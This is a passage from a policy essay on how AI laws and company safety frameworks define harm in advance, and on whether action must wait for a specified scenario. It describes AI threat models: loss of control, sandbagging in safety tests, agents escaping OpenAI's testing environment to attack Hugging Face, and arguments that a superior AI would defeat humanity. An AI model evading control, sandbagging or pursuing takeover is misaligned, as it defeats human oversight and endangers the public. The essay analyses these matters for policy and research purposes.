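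## How laws and company policies define harm in advance

OpenAI specifies harm on a small scale when it decides which alerts should stop work. Legislators and AI companies do this on a larger scale when they write down which harms a developer must guard against. Some of their laws and policies name interests, such as public health or fair elections, without specifying an amount of damage, while others specify the amount in deaths and dollars.

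### Named interests in European law

Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk from general-purpose AI models as a risk specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities". The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of the harm they do to fundamental rights, security, people's health and safety, or society in general. That harm can be "actual or reasonably foreseeable". The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build products on the models.

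The definition covers a broad range of things that could be harmed, but doesn't say how large the harm must be beyond "significant". Its narrowest phrase is "high-impact capabilities", which Hacker and colleagues explain as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Training the biased hiring model would take far fewer.

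The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks on their own services. Article 34 lists four kinds of systemic risk, but the Act does not define the term. The four are the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to civic discourse and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being.

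Hacker and colleagues think this list identifies systemic risks better than the AI Act does. They also report a criticism that the list's open wording exposes it to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. Experts from different fields can also reach defensible but incompatible accounts of the same risk. An engineer might measure how often a platform recommends false claims about voting, while a political scientist surveys trust in elections. If the first measure improves while the second gets worse, the Act doesn't specify which should take priority.

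Developers of the largest models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over a model
- offensive use in cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for other risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a developer lists possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, identifies the systemic ones, and writes scenarios for how each could occur. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls for at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

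The Code combines a short fixed list with a duty to search for other risks. But its safety chapter applies only to providers of general-purpose models, not to AI systems built on them. A model developer might list biased hiring among its scenarios, but the software vendor, which knows how many employers share the product, has no duties under the chapter. The AI Act regulates recruitment software separately as a high-risk system, but those rules apply to each product individually, so they are poorly suited to a harm that depends on how many employers buy the same one.

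### Deaths and dollars in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

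New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and did not say that these had to come from a single incident. Later amendments brought the Act close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's $1 billion threshold applies to a "single incident", which excludes many accumulative harms, however large their total. Suppose AI agents steal $2 million from each of 1,000 companies over a year. The losses come to $2 billion, but no single theft comes near the threshold. The thefts may count as one incident if investigators can show that one operation was behind them all. The single-incident requirement also means that a regulator doesn't have to work out how much of a year's crime to attribute to one model.

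In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. The framework gives more than 50 "fatalities" as an example of severe harm, while California's threshold also counts serious injuries. A poisoning that killed 30 people and seriously injured 200 would therefore meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI's framework might still cover the poisoning, because its figure is only an example.

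### OpenAI's five criteria

Companies also have policies that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** people can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
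- **Measurable:** OpenAI has, or can build, tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible account of the threat reaches the level of severe harm.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the outcome at that scale or cost, or with that kind of attacker, using tools from about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it.

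Three areas met the criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

The criteria cover most of a full specification. "Plausible" requires a pathway, "severe" requires a magnitude, and "measurable" requires a sign, though of the capability rather than the harm. The definition of severe harm already defines damage as deaths, injuries and financial losses. OpenAI can make partly specified risks "research categories", which it studies without setting full thresholds. One example is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use.

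Each definition also implies an exchange rate between people and money. California treats 50 deaths or serious injuries like $1 billion in property loss, or $20 million per person. If OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000 people and its "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the rate is $100 million per person. Both rates are far above the $100,000 per person implied by the Delphi study's scale. None of these texts explicitly puts a price on life, but a very high monetary threshold makes a policy less likely to cover economic harms.

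### Thresholds for capabilities

For each tracked area, OpenAI sets capability thresholds called High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. High capability requires adequate safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development too.

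A threshold of this kind lets a company act without predicting the attacker, the target or the date. OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. But OpenAI then has to show that its tests track the danger, which is difficult when nobody has seen the harm.

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in an unreleased model, Astra, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company acted on this uncertainty without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, and confirmed on 1 September that it had.

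By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that models were approaching or crossing thresholds the company first outlined in 2023. OpenAI paused some of its Astra work until it could meet a tougher security standard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead.

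The rewrite has not yet produced new published criteria, so the five from 2025 remain the latest. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI wants developers to aim for safety cases before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards.

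A company can define a harm precisely and still make its own response depend on what its competitors do. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The thresholds in version 3 concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but under version 3 Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

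### Three harms under each text

The table applies the texts to three invented cases. In the first, a small group uses an AI model to make a pathogen and kills 5,000 people. In the second, trust in elections falls by 2 percentage points a year, partly because of AI, and no single campaign is to blame. In the third, five large employers use the same biased hiring model and reject the same 10,000 qualified people. The verdicts are inferences from the texts' wording.

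| Text | Pathogen attack | Slow loss of trust in elections | Shared hiring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(65) | Yes | Only if specific to the most advanced models | Only if specific to the most advanced models |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, a named risk | Deliberate manipulation is named; the developer must identify anything else | Only if the developer identifies it |
| Digital Services Act | Only if a very large platform contributes | Yes, if a very large platform contributes | Only if a very large platform scores the applicants |
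| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Yes | Election interference is named, but without risk tiers | No |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | Yes | No | No |

The pathogen attack meets all five of OpenAI's criteria. It has a clear pathway, it kills thousands at once, and novices could not have carried it out with the tools of 2021. OpenAI also tests for it at stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to release.

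Harms to elections are harder to define in advance. OpenAI writes that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria", but does not say which criteria they fail. The most obvious obstacle is severity, because lost trust in elections does not correspond to a particular number of deaths or dollars of damage. The harm is also hard to measure, since researchers can test in an afternoon whether a chatbot changes someone's opinion, but not what millions of such conversations do to a country over ten years. The loss of trust is not instantaneous either, although it could still meet the last criterion if nobody knew how to restore it.

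The hiring model fails the "net new" criterion, since employers could have shared biased software in 2021. It also falls far short of the $200 billion severity threshold. If 10,000 people each lose $30,000 in wages, the damage is $300 million. Reaching the threshold would take about 6.7 million people losing $30,000 each, roughly the number of people unemployed in the United States in 2024.

Both slow harms fall outside California's definition. Neither involves mass casualties, property damage or a single incident, and neither requires the model to help build a weapon, commit a crime or evade control. Changing the threshold of 50 casualties would therefore not bring either harm within the definition.

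### What "reasonably foreseeable" requires

Most of these laws rely on the word "foreseeable", and companies have adopted it. One developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) defines systemic risks as those that "could reasonably foreseeably cause large-scale harm". Foreseeability serves as a specification in law because it ties a duty to harms that someone could have described beforehand. "Reasonably" normally makes the test objective, so it covers harms that a competent developer should have foreseen, even if the company chose not to look for them.

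Long before AI, courts had to decide how specifically someone must be able to foresee a harm to be liable for it. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), furnace oil leaked from a ship into Sydney harbour, caught fire during welding work and damaged a wharf. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the company operating the ship was not liable in negligence for the fire. The company could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but the evidence given did not show that it could have foreseen the oil burning on water.

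In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole in Edinburgh, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords found in his favour because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps unguarded. So a claimant generally has to show that the kind of harm was foreseeable, but not exactly how it would happen or how severe it would be.

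That leaves plenty of room for argument about what counts as a "kind" of harm, and about what the evidence shows. The owners of ships damaged in the Sydney fire sued separately and won, because the evidence in their case showed that the ship's engineer should have recognised a small risk of fire. These decisions are about negligence, and a regulator may read similar words in an AI statute differently.

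California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on foreseeability when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls July's attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which requires a minimum of 50 victims or a billion dollars in damage. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Bonta dismissing "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok".

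Whether Bonta is right depends on how broadly the attack is described. Escape and hacking were familiar dangers, but cooperation among hundreds of agents with separate tasks was not. If a judge reasons as the House of Lords did in *Hughes*, the unfamiliar way the attack happened will not help OpenAI much. The claims are still allegations, and a nuisance case may be decided on other questions.

In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it weakens any argument that the attack was unforeseeable.

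The California Attorney General also points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A company's published warnings can become evidence against it, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer shorter lists of risks. Under an objective test, a court can ask what other developers knew, which reduces the benefit of staying silent but probably does not remove it.

These laws impose no duty in advance for harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. A rule limited to foreseeable harm could have required controls on asbestos dust after Lucy Deane's report of 1898, but not on CFCs before 1974. The AI Act's definition also includes "actual" effects, so an unforeseen harm can count once it has happened, which helps only with later occurrences.

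### What companies promise about unknown risks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines whether companies commit to looking for unfamiliar harms. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They assessed twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

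The researchers gave each company a percentage on each criterion, for a total of 780 scores. For every score, they quoted the framework, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement. They then weighted the criteria to produce totals. For example, Anthropic scored 75 percent on having an executive in charge of risk because it described a similar position in detail. Microsoft scored 25 percent because it mentioned a related role without details, and the median company scored zero.

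| Area | Median company | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, for instance through open-ended testing. Their frameworks focused on categories of risk chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

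The scores measure only what companies promise in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these documents may not reflect practice, and a company may regularly run open-ended tests without mentioning them. The study also checked whether commitments were present without assessing their quality, and scoring involved judgement. The criteria came from a paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study, so a company could reasonably ask for an independent review of them. These limits cast little doubt on the near-zero scores, because anyone can check whether a public document contains a promise.

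The frameworks have changed since then, and signatories of the EU Code must now search for additional risks. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI says it uses "a variety of structured processes" to identify systemic risks, but it lists only the four categories that the Code requires every signatory to assess. OpenAI may have found other risks and judged them too minor or too uncertain to include, but outsiders can't tell from the list whether it searched for any.

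Stelling and colleagues also criticise vague language. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Companies will find it hard to satisfy both criticisms at once, because they can't set a measurable limit for a risk they haven't found. They can promise to look for unknown risks, and they can make that promise precise by stating how many hours testers will spend, who will do the testing and who must read the results.

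### Orphan risks and the case for counting

*Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a Future of Being Human paper by the risk researcher Andrew Maynard, compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks stay in the companies' own frameworks: whether people can measure the risk, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit it, and how much managing it would hurt the company's competitive position. He calls the risks that are filtered out "orphans". Maynard rewrote the paper from a draft by an Anthropic model, which is an odd choice for a paper that compares Anthropic with its rivals, but the documents it compares are public and dated.

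His main example is persuasion. From December 2023, OpenAI tracked it as one of four risks, each rated on a scale from low to critical. In April 2025, the company stopped tracking it, explaining that many persuasion risks needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that its usage policies and misuse investigations would continue. A forum post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that needing a response from society did not let OpenAI "off the hook", and objected that persuasion had not even become a research category.

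In May 2026, a similar risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in the framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown, and attributes the change to the law. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those that regulators select for it.

The return was only partial, because OpenAI sets three tiers of capability for each of the other named categories but none for manipulation, which it describes as "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing a model beforehand. That is plausible, because the harm depends on who runs the campaign and how many people it reaches. But without a threshold, OpenAI is not committed to any particular response, whatever it finds through that monitoring.

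The case for countable thresholds is that people can enforce them. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still unclear. A duty to avoid "undermining democracy" would be far harder to apply. Developers would not know what to do differently, and an official could use the phrase against a company whose chatbot gave unwelcome political answers. OpenAI argues separately for a high bar because the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size.

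This is a good defence of counting harms, but a weaker defence of counting only deaths and dollars, because people can also count diffuse harms like the one in the hiring case. A legislature could set a limit, perhaps 100, on the number of qualified people whom all five employers reject, and give a regulator access to the employers' decisions. Unrelated errors would keep the number well below the limit, while a shared model would push it far above.

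Trust in elections is a much harder case, because a survey can show that trust has fallen without showing that AI caused it. A developer facing a fine could blame a recession, a scandal or a badly run vote count, and the regulator would struggle to prove otherwise.

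## Whether action must wait until a harm is specified

The duties that developers in Europe and California have before a harm occurs mostly cover harms that someone could reasonably have foreseen. A government that fears other harms can wait until someone describes them fully, act on a partial description, or make society more resilient without specifying which harms it is preparing for. Defenders of these options often misunderstand one another because "action" can mean anything from funding research to banning a product, and a reason that justifies the research may be far too weak to justify the ban.

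### The demand for a concrete scenario

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI researchers and executives signed it. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, complained that the statement gave no tangible scenario. The signatories had not explained how AI would kill people, whereas most people know roughly how a pandemic or a nuclear war would.

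The same gap was visible three years later. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and millions of people learned that experts put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, sometimes far higher. Such odds give legislators a reason to worry but no specific harm to guard against.

The argument for requiring a specification has three premises:

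1. A measure prevents a harm by breaking the pathway that leads to it.
2. If nobody has described the pathway, nobody can choose a measure that breaks it, or check afterwards that it worked.
3. Every measure costs money or freedom, so its supporters owe everyone else a reason to expect that it will work.

It follows that the description has to come first.

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) similarly complain that most accounts of losing control of AI are "comparatively vague" and based on abstract reasoning. Researchers show that a catastrophe is conceivable, for instance because an AI system's goals might clash with people's, but don't explain how the system would turn those goals into large-scale damage. Dubber and Lazar add that this vagueness undermines the researchers' own cause, because readers may conclude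 that they can wait for clearer signs.

Their alternative is a specific threat, autonomous cyber-weapons that armed forces might build. To counter it, they propose political measures, AI defences and "analogue resilience", which includes keeping essential services able to run without computers. A power company that can operate its grid by hand would be safer from these weapons, and also from criminals and faulty updates. The measure would therefore be useful even if the scenario that helped them argue for it were wrong. This counts against the first premise, because one precaution can block many pathways to harm, including some that nobody has described.

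The second premise is also too strong. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice against scurvy in 1795, more than a century before anyone identified vitamin C. It knew the harm and a remedy without knowing the pathway. But it had thousands of sick sailors to learn from, and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so anyone who predicts one without a pathway needs another reason for confidence.

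### Predicting defeat without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on making advanced AI safe since 2001, uses chess as an example in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He asks what he is predicting when he calls Garry Kasparov a better player than another grandmaster. He cannot guess either player's next move, but he can predict that their game will end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won. A loss or a draw would prove him wrong.

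His everyday example is a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive even though he cannot predict any of the turns. To do so, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the roads.

Yudkowsky later applied the idea to AI. In a talk transcribed in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he said he could not predict how a conflict between humanity and a smarter AI would go, for the same reason that he could not predict how a listener would lose to the chess program Stockfish. If he could predict Stockfish's moves, he could play that well himself. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, adds in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* that the smarter an AI is, the harder its actions are to predict and the easier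 it is to predict that it will get what it wants.

The argument for AI therefore runs as follows:

1. Someone will build an AI system that is much better than people at steering events towards its goals.
2. Those goals will conflict with what people need.
3. In a conflict, the side that steers much better will almost certainly win, by moves that the other side cannot predict.

People can then predict that they would lose, even if they can't say how. Such a prediction covers two of the four parts of a specification: what would be harmed and how badly. It leaves out the pathway but includes a reason why the pathway has to be missing.

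This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a prediction without a pathway is empty. It is weaker as a reason to believe this particular prediction, partly because people know so much about chess players. The Elo rating system gives the share of points that a player can expect against an opponent rated d points lower:

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A 700-point rating lead gives an expected score of about 98 percent. Ratings are calculated from earlier results, so a prediction about Kasparov is closer to ordinary risk than to deep ambiguity. No such record exists for contests between humanity and a more capable AI.

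Chess also guarantees a conflict, because one player can win only if the other loses. Yudkowsky writes that he can predict Kasparov's result because he understands Kasparov's goals. Nobody knows what goals a future AI system would have. If it is good at reaching its goals, it will probably reach them, but whether people lose depends on whether those goals conflict with theirs, and the analogy assumes that they do.

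### From skill to power

Even a hostile and brilliant AI system would need a way to act on the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, stress this in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, by which they mean its ability to change its environment. They expect AI capabilities to keep growing but think people can stop capable systems from acquiring enough power to cause a catastrophe.

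This distinction is hard to see in chess because both players start with the same pieces. Stockfish with only a king could never checkmate a beginner, however well it played. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a forum essay, also concludes from chess programs that superintelligence "is not omnipotence". Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* points to physical limits that a rogue system would have to overcome and checkpoints where researchers could intervene.

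Barak and Edelman add two objections in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. In a real conflict, people can use their own AI tools, so an AI would face humans equipped with those tools. Long-term strategy may also reward intelligence less than chess does, because large societies are so chaotic that, beyond some point in the future, even a brilliant planner predicts no better than someone using a simple rule of thumb.

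Barak and Edelman's evidence includes test scores of Swedish men. On average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 6.7, below doctors at 7.4, but earned about three times as much. This fits the idea that leadership depends on more than intelligence, but the data cover only people, so they are weak evidence about a system far outside the human range. Barak and Edelman also wrote when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings, which is no longer true.

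Yudkowsky's side can reply that a skilled system could gain power it didn't start with, as a good player wins pieces during a game. With only an internet connection, it might earn money, steal passwords or persuade people to act for it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used skill to gain some power, though nothing like control of a country.

The deeper disagreement is about how much early tests can show. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a dangerously literal-minded system would fail early and not be given important tasks. Yudkowsky expects a truly dangerous system to differ from its weaker predecessors in ways that make their successes a poor guide, and he expects no second attempt if it fails. More tests on today's systems cannot fully settle this, because the dispute is about whether their results would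 apply to more dangerous systems.

So the chess argument is an answer to "How exactly?" only for people who already expect an AI system to have hostile goals and the means to pursue them. Other people are asking how the system would get those means. The argument also gives little help in choosing defences, since people can't block moves they can't predict. The natural advice is not to build such a system, and in his talk Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on large training runs, enforced even at the risk of armed conflict. Such a drastic measure needs much better support for the first two premises than an analogy can provide.

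### When a convincing scenario is dangerous

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that the more convincing a scenario of harm is, the more it may resemble instructions for causing it. A sceptic who asks exactly how someone could kill millions of people is asking for details that a responsible researcher should refuse to publish.

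If Nielsen is right, the absence of a published scenario is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a workable pathway to some catastrophe exists. If researchers who knew of one would publish it 90 percent of the time, their silence should lower the reader's estimate to 9 percent. If they would publish it only 30 percent of the time, the estimate should fall only to 41 percent.

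But the point could also protect bad arguments, because anyone can claim to have a scenario too dangerous to share. Officials could examine secret scenarios with independent experts, and Carpenter and colleagues suggested keeping some of theirs private. Secret review might be enough to justify a vaccine stockpile, but it would be a poor basis for restricting an entire industry, since the public would have to accept the restriction without seeing the reason.

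Nielsen's worry also applies mainly to attacks. Describing how a shared hiring model locks the same people out of work, or how trust in elections erodes, would help a terrorist very little. It is reasonable to ask for details from people who warn of slow institutional damage.

### Commitments that name a capability

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which Holden Karnofsky wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes a kind of rule that requires some description of a harm but not a full scenario. The rule takes the form "if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", and the developer delays release or development if the safeguards are not ready. In one of his examples, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that ordinary users could not easily get such help.

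OpenAI's capability thresholds work in a similar way. Such a rule doesn't have to specify the attacker or the target, because many attackers would need the same capability and tests may detect it before anyone uses it. People who disagree about when the capability will arrive, whether next year or in 2040, can also sign the same commitment, since it requires little more than testing until then.

The main weakness of conditional commitments is that they are easy to make while the capability seems remote but hard to keep once it arrives. Anthropic, for example, abandoned its pledge to pause. Legislators can make such commitments harder to abandon, but only if the condition is clear enough to enforce. A rule should also specify in advance what to do when tests are inconclusive, as they were for Astra. It could require safeguards unless tests rule the capability out.

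If-then commitments also fit some harms badly. Trust in elections might decline without any model crossing a capability threshold, and the hiring model causes harm with very modest abilities. For these harms, the condition could be a measurable change in society, such as the number of qualified applicants rejected by all five employers exceeding a limit. The condition can even leave out the harm, as in OpenAI's rule about severe alerts, but somebody still has to choose which sign will trigger action.

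### Resilience or extraordinary measures

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare without waiting for agreement on what will go wrong. They doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models to calculate from. But some measures limit damage from many causes, and few of them restrict anyone's freedom, so governments can justify them more easily than a ban.

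Narayanan and Kapoor borrow a scheme from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who describe four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution apply before a harm occurs, while liability and resilience are mainly responses to it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which they see as partly preventive because a society has to prepare in order to recover. Their proposals include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and support for a free press. They call most of these "no regret" policies, useful however AI develops.

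Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for policies such as encouraging the open release of powerful models. Wide access would help defenders and reduce the power of a few companies, but they accept that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. So a government that adopts this part of the resilience programme is taking a side in the disagreement about AI.

The journalist Derek Thompson draws a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he praises the 2025 essay and accepts that AI's economic effects have so far looked normal, but asks what happens if the essay's thesis is wrong. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 reply, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, he also argues that AI develops abilities that even its developers do not expect, so the government may have to stop companies from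 selling products that are too dangerous. He does not specify the details of these "extraordinary" rules.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider a government measure extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that are anticipated but not demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through emergency powers. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

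Kapoor and Narayanan's practical objection is that AI capabilities would spread despite restrictions. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI requires no similarly scarce material, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that widely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To keep a dangerous ability rare, a government would need ever wider powers, from licensing models to banning open ones. If a restriction does delay the spread by a few months, they want defenders to use that time.

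Kapoor and Narayanan point to the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites. Companies and governments responded with better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that government action might have reduced the damage. The example supports relying on resilience when each harm is small enough to survive, but Thompson doubts that this will be true of AI.

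The Hugging Face attack, two months after this exchange, partly supports both sides. The agents' unexpected cooperation fits Thompson's argument, but the attack happened during OpenAI's own tests, so a ban on selling dangerous products would not by itself have stopped it. By the time Thompson wrote *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026), dozens of politicians were calling for new AI safety rules.

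Governments rarely pay for resilience, which is the biggest problem with relying on it. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They reply that countries need competent policymaking for every new technology. That is true, but if a hospital's defences depend on reforming the federal government, it may wait a long time for them.

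### What resilience still has to know

A minister with $100 million for resilience has to choose between options such as buying backup generators for hospitals, expanding vaccine factories and supporting local newspapers, each of which would help against different harms. Even Narayanan and Kapoor include "developing defenses against identified AI risks" in their programme. They recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, which makes sense only because somebody has identified engineered pathogens as a danger.

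Still, building resilience doesn't require a full specification of the harm. If the minister knows that hospitals must keep working, she can pay them to practise three days without computers. The practice would help after a flood, a criminal attack, a bad software update or an assault by AI agents. She has to know what she wants to protect and roughly how bad its failure would be, but she doesn't have to know how the failure would happen.

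This works best when different causes produce the same failure. Generators would not help against a new virus, and neither generators nor vaccines would restore trust in elections. It may even be unclear what counts as keeping an institution working. A parliament, for example, can keep meeting and passing laws while losing its ability to hold officials to account.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt takes a related approach in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). A "black swan" is a rare and extreme event that takes people by surprise. Kolt argues that companies have little reason to prevent diffuse damage to society, since they do not bear the consequences, and proposes five principles of "algorithmic preparedness" for regulators. His concerns include AI systems that manipulate what people read and destabilise political institutions. These harms are already named, if only broadly, so his proposal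 suits partly specified harms better than completely unexpected ones.

### Harm that allows no recovery

If a harm is irreversible, such as one that nobody survives, resilience can help only by making it less likely that a shock turns into a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor include this in their definition of resilience, so their proposal covers more than cleaning up afterwards.

How much general preparation helps depends on how far it reduces the risk. If a society faces a 1 percent chance of irreversible collapse each year, cutting that chance by a quarter raises its odds of lasting a century from 37 to 47 percent. Raising them to 90 percent would require cutting the yearly chance by about nine tenths. General preparation alone is unlikely to achieve that, though a leaky restriction might not either.

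Narayanan and Kapoor would object to starting from 1 percent. In catastrophic misalignment, an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions on a huge scale. They call this a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers estimated about a 2 percent chance that YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question.

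The asteroid comparison supports doing research, but not necessarily delaying action until the research is done. Taking time to measure the asteroid did not make it more likely to hit. With AI, companies keep building more powerful systems during the research, and building one might be the only way to learn whether it is dangerous. Research is a safe alternative to restriction only if it shows whether a system is dangerous before someone builds it.

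A government that restricts AI to prevent one irreversible harm may increase the chance of another. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would leave many products dependent on the same models, so one flaw could affect all of them. They also fear a lasting concentration of power.

### Precaution and the worst case on the list

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle, which requires a government to avoid any activity that might cause serious harm, leaves the government with nothing it may do. Banning an activity might also cause serious harm, so the principle forbids the ban as well. For example, a regulator who blocks an AI diagnostic tool because it might misdiagnose patients also has to consider the patients the tool would have saved.

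Sunstein does defend precaution in some cases of Knightian uncertainty. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he considers the maximin rule, under which people choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. It needs no probabilities. The table gives an invented example, in billions of dollars:

| Policy | If nothing goes wrong | If the feared catastrophe happens |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | +100 | −1,000 |
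| Restricted release | +60 | −100 |

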